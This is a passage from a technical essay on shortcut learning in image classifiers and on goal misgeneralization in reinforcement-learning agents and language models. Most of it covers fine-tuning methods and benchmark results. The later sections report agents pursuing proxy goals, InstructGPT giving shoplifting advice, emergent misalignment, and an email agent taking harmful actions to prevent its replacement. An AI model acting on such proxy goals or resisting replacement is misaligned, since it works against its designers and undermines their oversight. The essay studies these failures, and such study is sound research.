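The earlier argument about the span of the labelled images suggests how this happens. Suppose a linear backbone computes *z* = *Bx* and the last layer computes the score *v*·*z*. Each gradient step changes *B* by a sum of multiples of *vx*ᵢᵀ, where *x*ᵢ is a labelled image. If a new image *x* is perpendicular to all the labelled ones, its representation *Bx* stays the same while *v* changes, so the last layer no longer suits that representation.

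Suppose the backbone computes *h* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ describes a bird's bill and *x*₂ its feet. Each feature is +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 when hidden, and both weights start at 1. A new last layer multiplies *h* by *v*, which starts close to zero. Fine-tuning updates *v* and the backbone weights together, using squared error with targets of +1 and −1. The labelled photographs show bills but no feet, so *b*₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, *v*² − *b*₁² stays at −1, so training ends at *b*₁ ≈ 1.27 and *v* ≈ 0.79. A waterbird with only its feet visible scores 0.79 instead of the target of 1.

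Kumar and colleagues propose LP-FT, which fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes all layers. In the example, the probe would set *v* to 1 and fit every label, so full fine-tuning would have nothing left to change. The feet would keep their full influence, but an unwanted cue in the same position would too. A little distortion may therefore help against inherited biases, which would fit Salman and colleagues' finding that the yellow square transferred less when they trained every layer.

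WiSE-FT, another way to limit distortion, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Zaazou and Thomas tested WiSE-FT and LP-FT with CLIP on Waterbirds. When 5% of the training images showed a bird against a conflicting background, LP-FT reached 72.6% accuracy on the worst group and WiSE-FT 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for a linear probe. When no training images had conflicting backgrounds, all three scored between 22% and 25%, so neither method resolves the ambiguity when the labels match both the bird and the background.

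### Keeping CLIP's sense of context

FD-Align is designed to preserve CLIP's spurious features during fine-tuning rather than remove them. Song and colleagues reason that a model that still recognises context can better separate it from the class.

Each context is represented by a sentence template, such as "a photo of the {class}", whose text vectors are averaged over all the class names. Discarding odd templates and merging similar ones leaves 20 context vectors. Comparing an image's vector with these gives a probability for each context. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus 20 times the divergence between these probabilities and those from the original CLIP.

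With 16 labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, FD-Align reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for full fine-tuning and 63.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning. On sketches of the same classes, it scored 43.5%, while the other two scored about 42%.

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the training classes of miniImageNet and tested it on 19 datasets, with one labelled image for each of five classes. FD-Align beat WiSE-FT on 14 of them. Its largest gain over the original CLIP was 12 points, on sketches. On traffic signs, it was about 1 point worse than the original CLIP with one label per class and 3 points worse with five. The researchers suggest that traffic-sign images contain little misleading context, so there is less for the constraint to protect against.

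These tests don't pair classes with particular backgrounds or report worst-group accuracy, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts. The templates describe the type of image more than the location, which may be why accuracy improved most on sketches and paintings. If CLIP associates a class with its usual surroundings, preserving its response to context could also preserve that bias.

### Training a backbone to ignore backgrounds

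Zaazou and Thomas take the opposite approach and use training to remove the background from the representation. Their method uses their finding that CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent an image as roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector.

One method pastes a cut-out object onto *K* random backgrounds, computes the frozen backbone's vector for each picture, and averages the vectors. The object's contribution is the same in every picture, while the backgrounds average out to nearly the same vector for all objects. The variance of the remaining background noise is proportional to 1/*K*. The average, rescaled to length 1, is the object's anchor *a*. The method then trains a copy of the backbone, *f*, on new composites *x* of the same object, using the loss 1 − cos(*f*(*x*), *a*), so that the object gets nearly the same vector on any background.

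The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for linear probes on CLIP. The control backbone was trained on the same composites, with ordinary class labels instead of anchors.

| Backbone | 95% of training backgrounds match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Trained with anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The result in the last column is consistent with the argument that labels can't distinguish the bird from the background when the two never conflict. The cut-outs supply the missing information, because whoever makes them decides which part of the picture matters. Making them can take less work than marking groups. With 50 cut-out objects and enough random backgrounds for each, worst-group accuracy stayed within 3% of the result with about 5,000. Using rough bounding boxes instead of exact outlines lowered it to 82.5%.

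Waterbirds is an easy test for this method because the anchors came from the same collections of birds and scenes as the benchmark. Zaazou and Thomas therefore also tested it on unedited photographs. Anchors raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on two pairs of similar bird species whose training backgrounds always matched the species. With CLIP, they raised it by 30 points on cars and trucks, although the cut-outs included no trucks.

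The method depends on the anchors. When the researchers replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one for each class, the backbone scored 90.2% on synthetic test images but as little as 11.7% on real ones. The method works only for cues that can be cut away from the object, so it can't separate hair colour from gender in CelebA. The retrained backbone is also worse at recognising scenes.

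## What unlabelled images can and cannot settle

Balanced training sets and images of birds cut out from their backgrounds correct a classifier because a person has indicated which part of the picture matters. Collecting unlabelled photographs takes much less effort. If every labelled bird appears on a background that matches its type, and the unlabelled photographs include gulls in forests, those photographs show that bird type and background can vary separately, but not which of the two the labels describe.

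### Why the pool leaves a tie

Suppose one user wants to sort photographs by bird and another wants to sort them by background. The argument has four steps:

1. In every labelled image the bird and the background match, so both rules fit all the labels.
2. Nobody has labelled the pool, and whoever collected it would have collected the same photographs for either user.
3. Both users therefore give a learning method exactly the same data, and it produces the same classifier for both.
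4. On a conflicting image the two rules give opposite labels. A classifier that is right on a share *a* of these images for one user is right on 1 − *a* for the other.

Accuracy on conflicting images, averaged over the two users, is 50% for any method and any pool size. The pool can still show that conflicting images exist and roughly how common they are, and it can help a network learn to recognise both birds and backgrounds. The remaining step is to choose between two rules, which takes far less information than learning either of them.

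Either of the first two steps can fail. The first fails if the labelled set includes even one gull in a forest, because that image contradicts the background rule, although a probe may memorise it. The second fails if the way the pool was collected reflects the task. For example, if every photograph has one bird near the centre and the scenery varies widely, the labels probably concern birds.

Class proportions can also help distinguish the intended feature from the shortcut, as they do in Waterbirds. Among the training images with matching backgrounds, 23% are labelled "waterbird". In the validation set, which researchers sometimes use as the pool, about 22% of images show a waterbird but half show water. Anyone who assumes that each class is equally common in both sets can therefore reject the rule that labels images by background, without needing another label. The same assumption would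 give the wrong answer for a user who did want to classify backgrounds.

A more general assumption is that labels usually name objects, so a method could prefer features inside the main object's outline. This works for Waterbirds but fails if the label is "fishing trip" or a type of habitat. The assumption comes from experience with other tasks, and unlabelled photographs cannot confirm that it holds for a new one.

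### Training on the classifier's own answers

The simplest way to use a pool of unlabelled images is pseudo-labelling. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a class of algorithms that use a model's outputs as labels for unlabelled samples and then train on them. A common version, also called self-training, trains a classifier on the labelled images, applies it to the pool, keeps its most confident predictions, and trains again on the enlarged set.

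The method can work well with few labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) takes the network's confident prediction on a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same prediction on a heavily altered version. It reached 88.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, four per class.

The earlier two-number example shows what can go wrong when the labels are ambiguous. The object is ±1 and the background is ±5. Their signs match in every labelled image, so the probe has weights (1, 5)/26. Suppose the probe labels every image in the pool, which contains equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background.

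| Image in the pool | Score before | Pseudo-label | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.00 | waterbird | 1.00 |
| Landbird on land | −1.00 | landbird | −1.00 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.92 | landbird | −1.00 |
| Landbird on water | 0.92 | waterbird | 1.00 |

The pseudo-labels follow the background. Retraining adds the constraint −*w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1 to the original *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (0, 0.2). The object's contribution to the score for a matching image falls from 4% to zero. The new probe fits every pseudo-label, so its training error is zero, but it misclassifies half the pool.

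A stricter confidence threshold does not help. Conflicting images have slightly lower scores than matching ones, so the most confident half of the pool contains only matching images, and training on them leaves the weights unchanged. Label-efficient methods generally face this problem. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) notes that wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce a model's errors, while overly strict thresholds may select mostly easy examples that add little.

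A few correctly labelled conflicts may not prevent this, because the wrong pseudo-labels can greatly outnumber them. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes models that follow inaccurate pseudo-labels and effectively ignore the trusted labels from a minority group.

Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, tested self-training on unlabelled pools in which the spurious correlation was absent. In one experiment, they tinted the labelled images of STL-10, a ten-class dataset, with a different colour for each class. In another, networks classified celebrities as men or women, and the labelled set contained only blond women and non-blond men. They compared a standard network with BagNet, which uses only small patches of the image, and with a network that received only outlines from an edge detector, which removes most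 colour.

| Network | Tinted STL-10, labels only | Tinted STL-10, with pool | CelebA, labels only | CelebA, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, self-trained | 14.0% | 17.6% | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| BagNet, self-trained | 13.1% | 13.5% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Outlines only, self-trained | 56.0% | 57.3% | 80.9% | 85.7% |
| BagNet, trained jointly with outlines network | 13.1% | 55.3% | 69.4% | 91.4% |

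The standard network's accuracy on tinted images stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although the unlabelled pool contained plenty of evidence that tint and class were separate. Self-training itself was not the problem, since without tints it had raised a standard network's accuracy on STL-10 from 53.7% to 59.9%.

The last row shows the effect of an extra assumption. In joint training, each network also trains on the other's confident pseudo-labels. The outlines network could barely use colour, so its pseudo-labels on the pool contradicted the tint, and BagNet had to rely on another feature to match them. Choosing an edge detector supplied the missing information about which feature to use, because it excluded colour in advance. If the labels had been meant to record the tint, the same procedure would have steered BagNet away from the intended feature.

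### When self-training removes a shortcut

Self-training can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* for a linear classifier whose weight vector has a fixed length. They assume that in the unlabelled pool the spurious feature is normally distributed and independent of the label, while the intended feature forms well-separated clusters. Training lowers the average of exp(−|*w*·*x*|), which pushes the scores *w*·*x* away from zero without using labels.

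Whether training increases or reduces reliance on the spurious feature depends on the classifier's starting point. Suppose the intended feature gives an image a score of *μ*, and the spurious feature adds normal noise with standard deviation *σ*. If *μ* = 3, raising *σ* from 0 to 1 raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.081, because the noise pushes some scores towards zero. Training therefore reduces the weight on the spurious feature. If the classifier ignores the intended feature (*μ* = 0), raising *σ* from 1 to 2 lowers the average loss from 0.52 to 0.34, so training increases that weight.

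The theorem therefore requires a starting classifier that is already fairly accurate on the pool and relies little on the spurious feature. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which a low initial loss is not enough, because most images are already classified with high confidence and only the uncertain minority affects training. Their result is consistent with the tie, because the starting classifier already relies mainly on the intended feature and training on the pool strengthens that reliance. If the coordinates in the worked example were swapped, so that the object was ±5 and the background ±1, pseudo-labelling would change the weights from (5, 1)/26 to (0.2, 0), and the classifier would no longer use the background.

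The cluster assumption also gives the intended feature an advantage it may not have in photographs. Land and water scenes form two groups, much as landbirds and waterbirds do, so the shape of the data does not show which feature is noise.

### Several classifiers that disagree

Instead of committing to one rule, a method can learn several and leave the choice to a person. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduce a method called DivDis that does this with one backbone and, usually, two last layers, or heads. Both heads must fit the labelled images, but training also makes their answers on the pool statistically independent. It does so by lowering their mutual information,

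*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln[*p*(*a*, *b*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))],

where *a* and *b* are the two heads' answers and the sum covers all combinations. An optional further term keeps each head's share of "waterbird" answers close to a chosen value, such as the share among the labels.

Independence is a better aim than maximum disagreement, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still uses the same feature. In a pool with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69, while a head that uses the bird and one that uses the background have zero. Four rules fit a labelled set in which bird and background always match, and these are the only two that are independent of each other.

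Lee and colleagues removed every conflicting image from the Waterbirds training set and used the validation images as the unlabelled pool. Ordinary training scored 7.0% on the worst group. The better of two separately trained networks, chosen after training, scored 36.0%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. DivDis still scored 77.5% without its term for class proportions, so the information in Waterbirds' class proportions does not explain most of the gain.

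Someone still has to choose between the two heads. If each head follows its rule perfectly, one labelled conflicting image is enough. The number of images a person must label to find one depends on how they pick them. With random picks, a 95% chance of finding one takes five labels if half the pool conflicts and, as calculated earlier, 59 if 5% does. Picking the image on which the heads differ most takes one label. In practice, heads make other mistakes too, and Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default. On pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one well-chosen label was enough, while random selection needed about 32. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels did better than two alternatives with 128, one of which refitted the last layer on a balanced set.

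Relying on one label makes annotation errors more serious. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, a single answer selects the wrong head 5% of the time, whereas a majority of three independent answers does so about 0.7% of the time. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at maps of the pixels that influenced each one. This provides the same kind of information as a label, because the person must know whether the digit or the vehicle matters.

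DivDis gained less on medical images. For detecting collapsed lungs, where the chest drain is a shortcut, the AUC on patients without a drain was 0.717 with ordinary training, 0.721 with pseudo-labelling and 0.737 with DivDis. The unlabelled pool had equal numbers of images with and without drains, so somebody had already identified the drains. On tissue slides from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 67.7% for simple pseudo-labelling and 71.0% for FixMatch. NoisyStudent, a stronger form of self-training, reached 86.7%, so training on a model's own answers can still work when the source of the images changes.

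### How the pool and backbone affect the candidates

DivDis works best when bird and background conflict in half of the unlabelled images. If they match in 95% of images and the classes are equally common, the bird and background rules have a mutual information of 0.49 nats, not far below the 0.69 of two identical heads, so training gains much less from having one head learn each rule.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second classifier to disagree with the first as often as possible. D-BAT worked best when the spurious and intended features conflicted in every unlabelled image, and DivDis worked best when they conflicted in half. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other proportions. Choosing between them therefore requires some idea of how common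 conflicts are, which is hard to know before identifying the spurious feature.

The backbone mattered almost as much. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which combination would do best. An MAE vision transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the models tested but did badly in every case. These figures assume that someone always picks the better of the two classifiers, so low accuracy reflects a failure of both to find the intended rule.

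Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers, and they prove that disagreement alone does not guarantee that any classifier is accurate. For example, one can choose eight ways to label four images so that any two agree on two images or on none. If one of the eight is correct, the other seven still differ from one another on at least half the images, but none is right on more than half. DivDis succeeds on Waterbirds because the network readily learns rules based on birds and backgrounds, which it does in large part because of pretraining.

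A method that happens to prefer birds can also score too well on Waterbirds, since only the bird rule counts as correct. HappyFaces, a benchmark for concept extrapolation, avoids this. It uses images of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on them. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries "HAPPY" and every other face carries "SAD", but some unlabelled images pair a smile with "SAD" or a non-smiling face with "HAPPY". The method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, because the user could want either. A person can then choose between them by labelling one image on which they differ.

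A HappyFaces score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on balanced test images. If both rely on the text, one scores 100% and the other 50%, averaging 75%, so only a higher score indicates that the method has found both features. DivDis again does best when the two features conflict in about half the unlabelled images. The benchmark favours methods that need fewer such images, because they are usually rare in ordinary collections.

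### Asking for the most useful labels

Active learning also has a person label a few images from the pool, but uses one classifier to choose them. Tamkin and colleagues used uncertainty sampling, which selects the images whose most probable class has the lowest probability. With two classes, these are the images whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50:50. On Waterbirds, they fine-tuned the backbone on 40 labelled images, labelled the five least certain images in the pool, retrained, and repeated this until they had added 320 labelled images.

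Pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold discards the images that uncertainty sampling selects. If a classifier uses both the bird and the background, it is less certain about images where the two conflict, because they pull its score in opposite directions. The classifier that Tamkin and colleagues trained selected far more of these images than random sampling would have, from both groups and not just from the rarer class.

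| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy over random selection | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Animal species in camera-trap photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Whether a person is present | 2 points | 1.6 times |

The last column compares how many labels uncertainty sampling needed to match the final accuracy of random selection. On Waterbirds, the gain grew with the share of images with matching backgrounds, and uncertainty sampling selected conflicting images more heavily relative to their frequency. This supports the explanation that uncertainty sampling helps by removing ambiguity. The iWildCam result has a different source, because the difficulty there comes from rare species and new camera locations rather than one known spurious feature. Two other measures of uncertainty also beat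 random selection there.

The gains depended on pretraining. When Tamkin and colleagues started from random weights, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or lowered accuracy. On Waterbirds, the untrained network selected too many images with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On iWildCam, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1k gained nothing from uncertainty sampling, but one of the same size pretrained on ImageNet-21k improved. A deeper network pretrained on ImageNet-21k did no better than the smaller one.

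To explain this, they trained linear classifiers to identify all four combinations of bird and background from the representation. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy was 40.2% with the pretrained backbone and 31.1% with random weights, compared with 25% for guessing. If bird and background are both easy to read from the representation, a classifier can detect when they conflict, but it can also use the background as a shortcut. Pretraining therefore helps resolve the ambiguity between the two while also making the shortcut easy to learn. The evidence is limited, since 40.2% is far from clean separation and pretraining changes much else about a network.

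### Confident shortcuts

Uncertainty sampling is least useful when the background dominates. In the two-number example with a background of ±*B*, a matching image scores 1 in favour of the predicted class, and a conflicting image scores (*B*² − 1)/(*B*² + 1). Suppose scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, 5% of the images in the pool conflict, and a person labels every image scoring between −0.5 and 0.5.

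| Size of background coordinate (*B*) | Average score of conflicting images | Conflicting share of images selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 13% |
| Object ignored entirely | 1.00 | 5% |

With *B* = 5, the classifier is nearly as confident on conflicting images as on matching ones, so most of the uncertain images are unusual for some other reason. If the classifier ignores the object, uncertainty sampling finds conflicts no more often than random selection. DivDis, which trains two heads to disagree, may still expose such a shortcut because it trains for a second rule even when the first gives confident predictions.

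Tamkin and colleagues also found that uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, on tissue slides and satellite images, which differ greatly from the ImageNet-21k images used to pretrain the backbone. They add that annotators must be reasonably accurate and that the method can only select images already in the pool. If every duck photograph in the pool comes from the same lake, someone has to photograph ducks elsewhere.

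## What image shortcuts show about proxy goals

A bird classifier that relies on the background mislabels a gull in a forest. A system that chooses actions can make a similar mistake over many steps, working competently towards something its designers did not want. Researchers study this failure mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A proxy goal is one that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

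### Capability, reward and goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that has learned from a reward *R* and then acts in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably there but earns little of *R* because it appears to optimise a different reward *R*′.

To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory *τ*, the sequence of states and moves. One treats it as the work of an agent seeking some reward, and the other as the output of a "device", a fixed rule without an aim:

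*p*ₐ(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over possible rewards *R*

*p*ᵈ(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*

Here *η* is the prior probability of each reward or device. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and *p*ₐ is larger than *p*ᵈ on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on simulated paths through a small grid. They moved the goal and had one simulated policy walk straight to the goal's old position. Under the formula, the probability that this policy was agent-like was 99.99%, compared with 7% for a policy that wandered at random. These are clear cases, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

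Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a broader definition that covers any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

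Both definitions exclude a plain loss of capability, such as when Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. The definitions also exclude a faulty reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it while behaving in ways its designers dislike, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on a correct reward. A system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

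Goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart from flawed training feedback in practice. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI meant it to be harmless. If the people rating its answers would have preferred a refusal, this was goal misgeneralization. But their instructions put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have rewarded the advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

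### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

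An agent running right sometimes hits a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent touched an invisible one. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, which suggests that the coin still had a slight influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

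"Reach the end" is only an approximate description of what the agent learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In 950 test images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

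### Following the red expert

The second example shows goal misgeneralization, though nobody designed it to. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order often accompanies it and sometimes disappears partway through. The agent learns to follow the partner and remember the route.

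In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the agent appears as a blue shape and its expert partner as a red one. The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. Over 100 test runs in worlds with five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert and scored far below a random policy. The agent receives its past reward as an input, so it had the information needed to detect that the route was wrong.

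The reward never favoured following as such, but the agent also had to predict where its partner was during training. This may have encouraged following, since it would make the partner's position prominent in the agent's representation.

### The analogy as an argument

Image shortcuts and these agents seem to have a common cause. Stated as an argument about a pretrained system that people fine-tune, the analogy has four premises:

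1. Several goals fit the training feedback.
2. Pretraining makes some of these goals easier to represent than others.
3. Training selects a goal that is easier to represent.
4. In new situations the system stays competent, while the selected goal departs from the intended one.

If all four premises hold, such a system can competently pursue something its designers did not intend, even though all the feedback was correct. Some of the premises have much more evidence than others.

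### Feedback that fits more than one goal

The first premise holds for a Waterbirds training set in which every background matches its bird. It also holds for CoinRun, where running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralization.

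Shah and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a numerical example of an assistant that books flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice once took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over one-stop flights costing 4 (at night) and 8 (by day). Another time she took a non-stop night flight costing 8 over one-stop flights costing 5 (at night) and 7 (by day). Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The weights (1, −5, 2) also reproduce both choices, because each time her flight was the only one without a stop.

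Suppose the assistant learns the second set and has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. The flights score −4 and −12 with Alice's weights but 4 and 11 with the assistant's, so the assistant books the more expensive night flight.

An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the training feedback doesn't fit that goal perfectly. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Although only apples earned points in training, an agent that overvalued shields still did well in 25 steps.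 Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

Researchers built most of these ambiguities themselves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their examples therefore provide little information about how often the problem occurs. Slightly more varied training can also reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

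That result is better than the image results would suggest, since fine-tuned networks still use the background in Waterbirds, where it conflicts with the bird in 5% of images. The number of conflicts may explain part of the difference. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, while Waterbirds has about 240 conflicting images, so the conflicting levels are harder to memorise.

Adding variety to training also requires knowing what to vary. The designers of the red-expert experiment did not think of including bad partners until the agent had followed one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant trained before 2020, which could learn that Alice wants to meet her friends in restaurants, when she actually wants to meet them wherever she prefers. No training example would have distinguished these two goals, because none included a pandemic.

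### Does earlier training make a goal easier?

Bias transfer in images directly supports the second premise. In their yellow-square experiment, Salman and colleagues held the fine-tuning labels fixed and varied only the pretraining.

The game-playing experiments provide no such test, because neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues describe pretraining their agents. Whatever made "move right" easier to learn than "fetch the coin" came from the game, the network's design and the training method.

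Shah and colleagues give one example with a pretrained model, the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. They prompted it with ten worked dialogues in which a computer requests the unknown values in an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 and then evaluates it. Every dialogue had exactly two unknowns. Gopher produced the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but for 6 + 2 it output "What's 6?" before the answer, even though, according to the prompt, the computer gives the answer once it has all the values. This closely resembles few-label image tasks in which all the labelled images of a class happen to share an incidental attribute. But the experiment used one model with one pretraining history, so it can't show that pretraining made this behaviour easier to learn than the intended one.

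A closer counterpart to the yellow square comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Copies that saw the documents but not the cheese data showed these tendencies less strongly, so the full effect needed both stages.

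Identical feedback therefore led to different values because of earlier training, as premises 2 and 3 together predict. But the earlier training in this test was a stronger influence than ordinary pretraining, because the documents gave a reason for the same preferences that fine-tuning would later teach, whereas many photographs of ducks on ponds give a model only a correlation. The researchers measured which items and opinions the models preferred, not what the models would do over many steps to promote them.

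Studies of emergent misalignment offer weaker evidence. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, though, the training examples are bad, and no intended goal fits them.

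In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This fits the second premise, but it is a correlation, and it may arise because some questions are easier to answer badly.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks that have an ordinary and a misaligned variant, and varied the share of misaligned variants from 32.5% to 100%. When the models were then fine-tuned on the misaligned variant of a hard task, the misbehaviour spread further to other tasks if that share had been higher. The spread, measured relative to the change on the hard task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. With an easy task, it stayed between 0.27 and 0.31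 regardless of that share. The paper suggests that a model needs earlier exposure only when the behaviour is hard to learn.

Enough fine-tuning might undo all of this, as it did with Wang and Russakovsky's biased backbones. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports something similar in language models. A model with an intermediate stage of training on code changed less during fine-tuning than one without it, but the two ended up with very similar representations.

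Li and colleagues' results suggest that earlier training matters most when later feedback is scarce, as it did with image backbones. They applied the same method to a realistic problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. Training Qwen2.5-32B on documents about the intended principles and then fine-tuning it cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning alone needed 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data to match the combined approach, depending on the model and the type of data. On one model, the two approaches converged when the fine-tuning set was large and included written-out reasoning.

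### Testing whether the easier goal wins

Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability support the third premise well for images. Langosco and colleagues expect it to hold for agents too, partly because a proxy may provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal, a reason that has no counterpart in classification. In one of their games, an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. An agent trained where keys were scarce later went out of its way to collect every key where keys were plentiful, even though only half were useful.

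They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, which would fit the third premise, since colour is present in the raw pixels and the agent has to learn to detect shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested that explanation by training over 1,000 agents and running more than 10 million test episodes. They reduced the mazes to a fixed 5 × 5 size without dead ends and used pure colours, which cut the GPU time needed to train an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. Each agent began from random weights. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels.

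Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The same training procedure had produced some agents that seemed to follow shape and others that seemed to follow colour.

This happens because an image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. A green line on a black background doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the gem. Both objects appear in the green grid, and to an agent that relies on it, the green line looks exactly like the line it learned to reach.

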